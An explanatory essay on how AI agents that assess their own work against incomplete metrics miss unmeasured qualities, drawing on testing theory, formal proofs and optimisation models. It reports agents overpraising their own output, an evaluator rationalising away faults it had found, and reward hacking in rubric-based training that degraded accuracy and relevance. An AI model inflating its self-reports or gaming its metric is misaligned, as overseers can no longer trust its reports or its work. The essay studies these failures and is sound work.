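# When AI agents grade their own work on metrics that omit dimensions of quality

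## How a measure of quality can be too narrow or too broad

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents now test, review and report on their own work, often against a score that covers only part of what makes the work good. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent that wrote a JavaScript function for slicing text that contains emoji. The function passed all 26 tests that the project's developers had written for it, but reviewers at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged the change unfit to merge into the project. They found that the agent's own tests were inadequate, the documentation and formatting had faults, and the code was wordy and ignored a helper function that the project already had. These reviewers were not the project's maintainers,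 who decide which changes go in, but in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), actual maintainers rejected roughly half of such test-passing changes.

The reviewers estimated that the repair would have taken about fifteen minutes, but the 26 passing tests did not reveal that it was needed. A few terms help explain what the tests missed. A *construct* is the quality or ability that a score stands for, such as "good research" or "mergeable code". A *dimension of quality* is one aspect of the construct that can vary while the others stay fixed. For example, two functions can return identical results but differ in how easily a stranger could maintain them. A *metric* is any rule that turns a piece of work into a score, such as a test suite, a rubric (a written list of criteria with points for each) or a model judge (a language model that grades work). METR divided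 mergeable code into five dimensions: core functionality, test coverage, documentation, formatting and other code quality. The developers' tests covered only core functionality.

An agent's judgement of its own work, or *self-assessment*, can take the form of tests that it writes and runs, or a final report on what it did and how it knows that the result works. In its prompt, METR asked the agent for both, telling it to test its solution, run the project's formatting checks and put evidence of success into the description of the change. Self-assessment also covers review by another instance of the same model. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described how one of its Claude agents built web applications while another opened each one in a browser, clicked through it and graded it. Anthropic's engineer separated the roles because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently,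 even when a person would have found it plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient, but tuning it to be sceptical was far easier than tuning the builder.

The agent that assesses the work often helps set the metric, whether or not it is separate from the agent that did the work. Before each stage of Anthropic's builds, the building and assessing agents negotiated what "done" would mean, and one stage had 27 criteria. Even a list that long can omit a quality that neither agent thought to propose.

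### Messick's two threats to validity

Whether a score means what its users take it to mean is an old question in psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea of construct validity, which a committee of the American Psychological Association had introduced a few years earlier. The idea was meant for attributes such as anxiety proneness, for which no single criterion is fully adequate. Investigators must therefore gather many kinds of evidence to work out which constructs account for the variation in the scores. Expert judgement needs the same scrutiny. In one of the paper's examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to treat that rating as sounder than a test result. Software maintainers' judgements need similar scrutiny, because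 METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

Forty years later Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described two major threats to construct validity. Under *construct underrepresentation* the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions of the construct. Under *construct-irrelevant variance* it is too broad, and the scores move with something that does not belong to the construct. The movement has to be systematic; random error is a separate problem. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, gives "deficiency" and "contamination" as alternative names. A general anxiety test that records only bodily reactions is deficient. A reading test on which the score depends partly on how well a child writes is contaminated. (In AI research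 "contamination" usually has a narrower meaning: a model has met the test questions or their answers in training.)

This vocabulary applies to code and research reports as well as to people taking exams. Messick used "score" for any summary of performance, including ratings, portfolios and work samples, and mentioned the quality of artistic products as something a score might describe.

Irrelevant variance can push a score down or up. Messick called the downward kind construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a history test written in convoluted prose gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history warrants. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises a score, as when a musician has already practised the piece used in a sight-reading test. Both have close counterparts in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects on which hidden tests decide whether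 a model has solved the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so many correct solutions fail before their behaviour is tested. Another task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which is also missing from the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that task shows it recalling the parameter from the later history of the project. An unstated requirement of this kind hinders a model that has never seen the solution and helps one that has, so a single flaw in a test can produce both difficulty and easiness.

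The terminology can mislead because OpenAI and Messick use "narrow" differently. OpenAI calls tests "narrow" when they require one particular implementation and "wide" when they check for functions that the task description never requested. In Messick's terms, both are construct-irrelevant difficulty. An assessment that is too narrow in his sense would be a test suite that accepts work with faults it cannot detect, like the suite for the emoji function.

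According to Messick, both threats are at work in every assessment. The *Standards* chapter *Validity* makes the slightly weaker claim that nearly all tests leave out elements that some potential users want and include others that some consider inappropriate. Users can differ on this because people disagree about where a construct ends. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the target in a test of "mathematical power", a larger construct that the American mathematics teachers' council had defined to include both communication and knowledge.

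In software too, whether a measure such as a test suite underrepresents quality depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A pass may be good evidence that a function returns the right results but poor evidence that a maintainer should accept the change. In 2025 METR counted an agent's inadequate tests as a reason not to merge, but for the 2026 study it told maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents for proper ones. METR also cautioned in 2025 that the two projects it studied were large and mature, with very high standards of documentation and formatting, and that plenty of software gets by with less.

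This is close to the position that most testing experts now share. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the *Standards*, which applies validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, not to the test itself. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler definition in 2004, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Shepard replies that test scores usually have several causes, and asks whether anyone would be content with an intelligence test on which people could also score higher by practising similar questions beforehand. The `edit_only` case is very similar. The broader definition seems more useful for agents' work, because the serious mistake is usually deciding to merge, publish or deploy on the basis of a passing score, rather than believing that tests measure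 something.

### A worked example with four pieces of work

Suppose that the true quality of a piece of code, Q, is the sum of two dimensions: q₁, whether it gives correct results, and q₂, how easy it is to maintain. A model judge grades the code for correctness alone, but it also gives higher marks to work that comes with a long explanation. Call that bonus z. Then

Q = q₁ + q₂

S = q₁ + z

where S is the score. The score leaves out q₂, so it underrepresents the construct, and it takes in z, which is irrelevant to it.

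| Work | q₁ (correctness) | q₂ (maintainability) | z (bonus for length) | True quality Q | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

A and B get the same score on S, although A is three points better. C and D are equally good, but D scores four points higher. Ranking the work by S puts D first, ahead of A, the best of the four, and C last, below B, the worst.

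Only one of the two errors produces a difference in scores that an investigator can try to explain. The gap between C and D raises Cronbach and Meehl's question about what accounts for the variation. The investigator can compare the two pieces, see that they are equally correct, and notice that D has a much longer explanation. Cutting the explanation and running the judge again would confirm that the length raised the score, because D would fall from 9 to 5. A and B both scored 7, so their scores give the investigator no reason to start a similar inquiry.

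The variance of the score makes the same point in general:

Var(S) = Var(q₁) + Var(z) + 2 Cov(q₁, z)

Maintainability (q₂) does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation. An investigator could account for all the variation in the scores, correct the judge's bias toward long explanations, and still have no reason to suspect that q₂ exists.

The asymmetry has limits. An irrelevant factor can be detected from the scores only if it varies. If every submission came with the same long explanation, all the scores would rise by the same amount and nobody comparing them would notice. Two pieces of equal quality can also get different scores without any irrelevant factor. Without z, a piece with q₁ = 6 and q₂ = 2 scores 6, and one with q₁ = 2 and q₂ = 6 scores 2, though both have a true quality of 8. An investigator who traced that gap would find a real difference in correctness and would probably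 look no further.

Omitting q₂ can be harmless. If correct code tends to be maintainable, q₁ and q₂ rise and fall together, and S is a fair guide to Q. But nobody can tell from the scores alone whether this holds. Someone has to think of q₂ and measure it separately, at least on a sample of the work. The reviewers of the emoji function could see the missing dimensions because they had their own list of five and did not rely on the test results.

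### Unperceived, unscored and underweighted qualities

Messick's distinction concerns the measure. With self-assessment there is an assessor to consider too, and q₂ can drop out either because the assessor fails to register it or because the metric gives it no effect. Let p be the assessor's reading of q₂, and w the weight that this reading has in the result:

S = q₁ + wp + z

A quality is *underweighted* if the assessor notices it but gives it too little weight or fails to act on it. It is *unscored* if the assessor can tell good from bad on it but the metric omits it, so w is zero. It is *unperceived* if the assessor cannot tell good from bad on it, so p is the same for A and B.

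Underweighting is the easiest to catch, because the assessor's own records contain the evidence. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator identified real faults, then produced reasons to treat them as minor and approved the work. The engineer found these cases by reading the evaluator's logs for verdicts that differed from a human's, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. A larger weight is one remedy, but it may not be enough. With w = 0.1 and accurate readings, A scores 7.4 and B scores 7.1, so both meet a pass mark of 7. With w = 1, they score 11 and 8, and B still passes because its correctness makes up for its poor maintainability. Messick noticed that strength in some skills can offset weakness in others in the total score of an algebra placement test, and contrasted this with scoring that sets a minimum for each skill. Anthropic set minimums, so a stage of the build failed if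 any criterion fell below its threshold. A minimum of 2 for maintainability would fail B however correct it was.

The logs contain no record of a quality that was never scored, so the remedy is to name that quality explicitly. The chapter *Unified validity and threats* recommends checking a test against an outline of the construct, which should reveal a missing aspect, and consulting subject-matter experts. Similarly, in Anthropic's work on web design, Claude produced competent but bland pages by default, so the engineer wrote criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and emphasized the first two because the model already did well on the others. The pages improved from the first draft, before the evaluator had given any feedback, which suggests that the model could already act on the criteria once its instructions included them. However, a new criterion can also introduce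 irrelevant variance. The phrase "museum quality" in the instructions pushed the designs towards one particular look, which a designer may or may not consider part of good design.

Adding a criterion for a quality, or giving it more weight, does not help if the assessor cannot perceive that quality. If the assessor rates both A and B 2 for maintainability, each scores 7 + 2w, so they stay tied at every value of w. The metric looks more complete because the rubric now includes maintainability, but it carries no more information about q₂. The metric may even get worse, because an assessor that cannot judge maintainability may score something else instead, such as the quantity of comments in the code. The new criterion then contaminates the metric. The *Standards* chapter *Validity* calls for a check against this in human judges, who may be marking the handwriting instead of the essay.

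Sometimes an evaluator misses a flaw only because it did not look. Anthropic's evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. Longer testing or better tools can fix this. A harder case from the same project involved an application for making video games. Users had to create characters and objects before they could fill a level, but nothing in the interface told them so. The flaw was still there after the evaluator's reviews. The engineer found it by using the program and attributed it to a gap in the model's product intuition. The flaw may simply not have been scored, and the evaluator might have identified it if asked directly. One way to find out would be to show the evaluator two versions that differ only in this respect and ask which is better.

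But only someone who already has the flaw in mind can build that pair of versions. If nobody has named the quality, the assessor has to learn of the difference from outside, through a user who gets stuck, a reviewer with different training, or a failure months later, unless it can detect its own blind spot. Whether an assessor can do that is a question that could be settled by formal proof.

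## Whether an assessor can discover what it does not perceive

A proof in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) suggests that an assessor cannot discover its own blind spots by examining one piece of work at a time. The paper treats an assessor, whether a person or a language model, as sorting all possible inputs into classes (a partition). Two pieces of work share a class if the assessor cannot tell them apart. The proof's one assumption is that the assessor's response to a piece of work depends only on the work's class.

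Let P(s) be what the assessor perceives of a piece of work s, and let E be the rule that turns perceptions into responses, so the response to s is E(P(s)). Take A and B from the earlier worked example, which are equally correct although A is much easier to maintain. If the assessor perceives no difference between them, then P(A) = P(B), so E(P(A)) = E(P(B)) for any rule E. The assessor must therefore give A and B the same verdict, as well as the same score, list of faults, or anything else it computes from its perceptions. A longer rubric does not help. In one of Mahran's examples, a judge reads only the final answer of a worked solution. Adding criteria about final answers will not let that judge distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer.

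The assumption excludes memory, because the same input must always get the same response. It allows random sampling if the random seed counts as part of the input. It also doesn't specify what counts as part of the assessor. If the assessor is the bare model, a new prompt is a new input, but if it is the whole deployed system, a new prompt or tool creates a new assessor, possibly with different classes. The limit applies to an assessor as configured, so the proof does not rule out removing a blind spot with better tools.

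The proof is so short that it is nearly a tautology. It rules out some remedies once an agent confuses certain works, but it doesn't show which works a particular agent confuses.

### Competence and honest self-reports

Suppose a project should accept one piece of work, A, and reject another, B. An assessor that cannot tell them apart gives both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Telling them apart is therefore necessary for judging them correctly, but it is not sufficient. A program that copies its input word for word gives a different output for each different piece of work without understanding any of them.

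*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) offers a more realistic case, with pairs of assistant replies that differ only in how they use what the user said earlier. Model evaluators labelled each reply as right, as neglecting a preference that applied, or as relying on one that did not. Of the replies that neglected a preference, they labelled 26.6% as relying on one that did not apply. In these cases the evaluators had evidently detected an error but misidentified it. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly.

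Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, adapt a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, to state what information a judge needs. The information must distinguish any two situations that deserve different verdicts, but it need not distinguish situations that deserve the same one. In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that read only the reply found no error in three separate runs, but it flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

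Stronger judges did not make up for missing source documents. On a benchmark where judges check claims against a source, the best of three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (0.5 is chance) without the source, while the worst reached 0.775 with it. These measurements support this conclusion better than the theory does, because only 32 of the 81 predictions Kumar and colleagues tested met the criterion they had set beforehand.

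This also limits self-reports. Suppose someone asks the agent after each review whether the work has any quality the agent could not judge. Even an honest answer is computed from what the agent perceived, so it is the same for A and B. The agent might truthfully answer "yes" both times, but those answers would not show that A and B differ.

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, reaches a related conclusion through epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. Let Ω be the set of all situations that could arise, and for any set of situations E let KE be those in which the agent knows that E holds. Rathke assumes that the agent knows only true things, so KE lies inside E, and that if E implies F, then knowing E implies knowing F. KΩ then marks the full reach of the agent's knowledge. Call whatever lies outside it G, the gap. Knowledge of the gap, KG, would have to lie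 inside G by the first assumption, and inside KΩ by the second, because G is part of Ω. Those two regions do not overlap, so KG is empty. Introspection about the gap yields nothing whether or not the agent has one. (Many models in this literature assume from the start that KΩ equals Ω, which leaves no gap to discuss.)

People often know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) gives the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of relevant things that the doctor is not, but cannot name any of them. The paper's logic distinguishes knowing that there is something one is unaware of from knowing, of a particular thing, that one is unaware of it. An agent could similarly end every report by saying that a maintainer may notice faults the agent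 has missed. That may be a good reason to ask a maintainer, but the same remark would appear under both A and B, so it cannot help anyone decide which to send.

### When another assessor helps

A group of assessors can tell two pieces of work apart if at least one member can. Adding an assessor therefore lets the group tell more pairs apart if and only if the new assessor can distinguish a pair that no existing member can.

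Suppose a piece of work can be correct or not, documented or not, and maintainable or not, which gives eight kinds of work. An agent can tell whether a piece is correct and whether it is documented, but not whether it is maintainable. A specialist can tell only whether it is maintainable.

| Kind | Correct | Documented | Maintainable | Agent's class | Specialist's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
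| 1 | yes | yes | yes | I | X |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | I | Y |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | II | X |
| 4 | yes | no | no | II | Y |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | III | X |
| 6 | no | yes | no | III | Y |
| 7 | no | no | yes | IV | X |
| 8 | no | no | no | IV | Y |

The eight kinds form 28 pairs. The agent has four classes and separates 24 of the pairs. A second copy of the agent separates the same 24, so adding it still leaves four classes. The specialist has only two classes and separates 16 pairs, so by this count it is a much weaker assessor. The agent also separates 12 of those 16, but the other four are the ones it merges, so together the two can identify all eight kinds. A reviewer who sees only correctness would also have two classes and separate 16 pairs, but would add nothing because the agent already separates all 16.

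How much the agent's blindness matters depends on the decision. If the project accepts only work with all three qualities, only the confusion between kinds 1 and 2 does harm, because kinds 3 to 8 are all rejected anyway. If the project is deciding what needs repair, all four confusions matter.

The criterion describes what a group could tell apart if it kept every member's verdict, but a majority vote may lose some of those distinctions. If two copies of the agent sit on a panel with the specialist, they will outvote the specialist on kind 2 every time. Setting a minimum for each quality, as Anthropic did for its builds, would preserve the specialist's objection.

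*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment on 30 pieces of software work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Separate reviews by the model that had written the work overlapped by 52.2%, meaning that only about half of the errors found by either review were found by both, so a second copy did add something. This does not refute the criterion, which concerns distinctions that the model never draws. A model can miss an error in one run and catch it in another, and repeating the review recovers errors of that sort.

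One review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. A lightweight outside model scored no higher on its own than the original model did, which is a reason not to assume that every lightweight second model will act as the specialist in the table. However, a reviewer's score on its own does not show how much it would add to another reviewer's findings.

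Buying from a different developer is a crude way to get different classes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

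Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims would both be wrong on 0.5% of those claims if their errors were independent. With the same error rates, they could both be wrong on as many as 5%. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors. Shared errors don't prove shared classes, but someone who picks a second assessor by its benchmark score may well pick one that misses the same things.

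In the partition model, an extra assessor can never do harm because the group can ignore it, but acting on its reports is riskier. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions the answers were supposed to follow. The share of requirements satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without any advice, it was 87%.

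### Possible ways around the limit

The proof itself contains the most important qualification. As Mahran notes, two pieces of work side by side form a third input, and the assessor's classes for single works do not determine how it will respond to the pair. Hsee (1996) showed in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* how much this can matter for people. Students said what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Those who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but those who saw both offered more for the larger one. Everyone could read the number of entries, but without a comparison most had no idea whether 10,000 was a lot.

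Comparing responses directly can also help model judges, partly because their scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about twenty score values and gave the same score to 67% of pairs. Asking it which response was better recovered some of the lost information. Equal scores for two responses are therefore weak evidence that a judge cannot tell them apart.

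An assessor's preference for one response over another is weak evidence that it perceives a difference between them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes judges whose average scores for two sets of responses differed by less than half a point out of ten. When forced to choose, the judges still picked winners, but they often chose differently when asked again. The proof also applies to comparisons. If a judge cannot tell "A then B" from "B then A", it must give both orders the same answer, such as "the first is better", and one of those answers is wrong. Swapping the order is therefore an easy way to test whether a comparison has revealed a real difference.

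Inconsistent answers can reveal a model's ignorance even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, the same statement with "larger" in place of "smaller". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that accepts only the true one. The test also covers only what someone has thought to ask about, so it could reveal contradictions in an agent's opinions about maintainability only if someone asked about maintainability.

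An agent can also learn from other people's verdicts. If maintainers keep accepting work like A and rejecting work like B, an agent with a record of those decisions can infer that the maintainers see something it does not. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes an agent without memory. However, Rathke shows that learning something new reveals a gap in what the agent used to know, but not whether other gaps remain. Mahran also points out that an agent can find out that a supervisor separates two works without being able to check that the supervisor is right. An agent blind to maintainability would struggle to tell a maintainer who responds to real differences in it from one who is inconsistent. The METR maintainers' rejections of already merged changes suggest that human verdicts do contain such inconsistency. An explanation helps more than a bare verdict because it gives the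 agent a quality to look for.

Real perception also comes in degrees, whereas the classes in Mahran's model are all-or-nothing. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a language model checked wrong answers that it had not produced. It changed the answer in 75% of cases with the hardest wrong answers, 93% with easier ones and 99% with unrelated ones. Mahran leaves open whether the results carry over to graded perception, but the paper's bound on lucky guesses suggests a way to test whether an assessor can tell A from B. An assessor that cannot, and accepts each with probability λ, will accept A and reject B with probability λ(1 − λ), which is never more than a quarter. Its chance of getting both right five times in a row is therefore at most 1 in 1,024.

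Running the same model many times as a judge helps only if the model detects the quality in question at least slightly. Suppose a judge accepts A 60% of the time and B 50% of the time. A hundred verdicts on each could easily fail to show the difference, but four hundred on each would probably make it clear. If the model can't detect the quality at all, more verdicts won't help.

Finally, a general-purpose model has been trained on a great deal of writing about software and may be able to name qualities that it never applies in its own reviews. The partition model does not capture this ability. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, distinguishes being uncertain about something from having no conception of it. An agent that knows the word "maintainability" but cannot recognise it in code may sort code into the same classes as an agent that has never met the idea.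 Economists have long used partitions to represent what people know, but *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) summarises a classic impossibility result indicating that standard models of this type cannot properly represent unawareness. Mahran's proof is best read as limiting which works an agent can tell apart, but not which concepts it can list.

An agent that writes a useful list of quality dimensions may still be unable to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but then often failed to use the same concepts in classifying, writing or editing. An agent might therefore add maintainability to a rubric and have a maintainer score it.

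### Which omissions the proof covers

The proof covers only qualities that a given assessor does not perceive when asked a given question. Many apparent blind spots have other causes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of fourteen open models. The models could correct an error when it came from a user or a tool, but on average they left 64.5% of identical errors uncorrected in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this failure rate by 89.3%. The models could recognise the errors but did not act on them, so this is a case of underweighting.

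Other failures are harder to correct. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether six models would accept wrong answers to medical questions about images. Even in a fresh session, with no indication of which model had produced each answer, all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. One plausible explanation is that whatever led a model to make an error also keeps it from noticing the error, as the partition model would predict. A preference for familiar answers could also produce these figures.

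The proof does not cover a quality that the assessor perceives but does not score, as long as someone can ask about it, because the assessor can tell A from B and report the difference. But A and B receive the same score, so anyone who sees only the score cannot tell them apart, just as a blind assessor cannot. A training procedure that rewards work by its score will also reward A and B equally.

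## What happens to unmeasured qualities when work is optimised for a score

Using a score that omits maintainability to compare existing code may produce a wrong ranking, but it doesn't change the code. Optimising for the score changes which code an agent writes or a developer keeps, whether the developer picks the highest-scoring of many attempts or trains a model to score higher. If maintainable code takes effort that could otherwise go into passing tests, either method can leave the developer with worse code than if no score had been used.

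### An example with ten units of effort

Suppose an agent divides ten units of effort between correctness, which gets a units, and maintainability, which gets b. The score is √a, so it depends only on correctness, and each extra unit of effort spent there raises it by less than the one before. The value of the work depends on both qualities, and the table shows three ways they might combine.

| a | b | Score √a | Value if √a + √b | Value if √(ab) | Value if a + b |
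|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.00 | 10 |

Suppose an agent splits 10 units of effort between making code correct (a) and making it maintainable (b), and its score is √a. Moving from an even split to a = 10 raises the score from 2.24 to 3.16. If the code's value is √a + √b, the move lowers it from 4.47 to 3.16. If the value is √(ab), it falls from 5 to 0, because code that nobody can maintain is then worthless, however correct it is. If the value is a + b, every unit of effort adds the same amount, so value stays at 10 and the omission does no harm.

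The effect of optimisation also depends on where the agent starts. An agent that begins at a = 1 produces better work as it pursues the score, until it reaches the even split. After that, value starts to fall in the first two cases, so good early results are a poor guide to what more optimisation will do.

All of this assumes that the two qualities compete for the same ten units. If the agent could raise a from 5 to 10 and keep b at 5, value would rise from 4.47 to 5.40 in the first case and from 5 to 7.07 in the second. Some work improves both qualities. Splitting a tangled function into simple parts can make it easier to get right and to maintain, so an agent that does this only to raise its score would also improve maintainability.

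### Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills the tests cover.

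In a two-task version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that the employer cannot. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

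B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how steeply the cost of that effort rises. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if one makes the other easier. In the denominator, σ² is the random error in the measure and r is the worker's dislike of risk. Higher values of either lower the rate because the employer has to compensate the worker for pay that depends on luck.

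With r = 0 and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal to 1, the formula reduces to α = 1 − C₁₂. The best rate is 1 if the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), 0.5 if C₁₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 if C₁₂ is −0.5. It is zero if C₁₂ is 1, because every unit of effort the bonus draws to the measured task is taken from an equally valuable task. This result doesn't depend on how accurate the measure is, so strongly rewarding a test suite score could be a mistake even if the suite measured correctness perfectly.

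Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best under three conditions, which they illustrate with a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail.

- An hour on one task costs the builder exactly as much as an hour on the other.
- The job is worth nothing to the owner without some of the unmeasured effort.
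- The builder will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and will divide it as the owner asks.

Any bonus for speed then moves all the builder's effort to speed, and the job becomes worthless. The value in the table's √(ab) column is likewise zero when no effort goes to b. With √a + √b, the unmeasured quality is not essential, and a strong incentive may be worthwhile if it greatly increases total effort. For example, 25 units spent entirely on a would give a value of 5, compared with 4.47 from an even split of ten, though the burden of the extra effort must be weighed against that gain.

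Limits on the length of a model's answers and the number of steps an agent can take are comparable to a worker's limited hours. The third condition also has a rough counterpart: a language model already writes somewhat readable code before it is rewarded for passing tests, though strong rewards can erode that habit. Besides weaker incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting the job so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest.

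### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete objectives

The economic model finds the best contract for a worker who responds to pay. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask instead when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm if a machine pursues it without limit. Their model describes the world by L attributes, each with a minimum value. The designer's utility U rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the machine a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine maximises it.

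Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. In the effort example, b falls to 0. The result need not be bad, as they point out and the a + b column shows.

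The main theorem shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to any given level u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough and that, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is bounded. Bounded means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a machine can pursue without permanently driving utility below u.

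In the √a + √b case, the loss cannot exceed 1.31 because effort on maintainability cannot go below zero. An agent that could also delete a project's documentation or weaken its existing tests could make maintainability worse than it was at the start, so the loss could be larger.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the machine maximises it by setting those two to 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a utility of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes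 the proxy contains.

One remedy in the paper is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, but this restriction is hard to enforce when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Another is for the designer to revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes on which a unit of resources would currently add the most utility. Utility then rises in each interval, as long as the machine wastes no resources and changes the attributes slowly compared with how often the proxy is revised. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In the effort example, a designer who started at a = 1 would reward correctness until the two qualities mattered equally, at a = 5.

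Revising the proxy requires the designer to know what each omitted attribute is worth, so it does little to protect attributes nobody has noticed. Limiting how much the agent changes may protect some of them because it doesn't require a complete list of attributes. For example, telling a coding agent to alter as few lines as possible may preserve good features of the existing code that neither the user nor the agent could name.

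### Training on incomplete rubrics

Experiments from 2026 show similar losses in language models. In the usual set-up, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge model marks each against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Quality can then fall because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric has gaps. To separate these causes, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had three stronger models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

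The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the questions were medical. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
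| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

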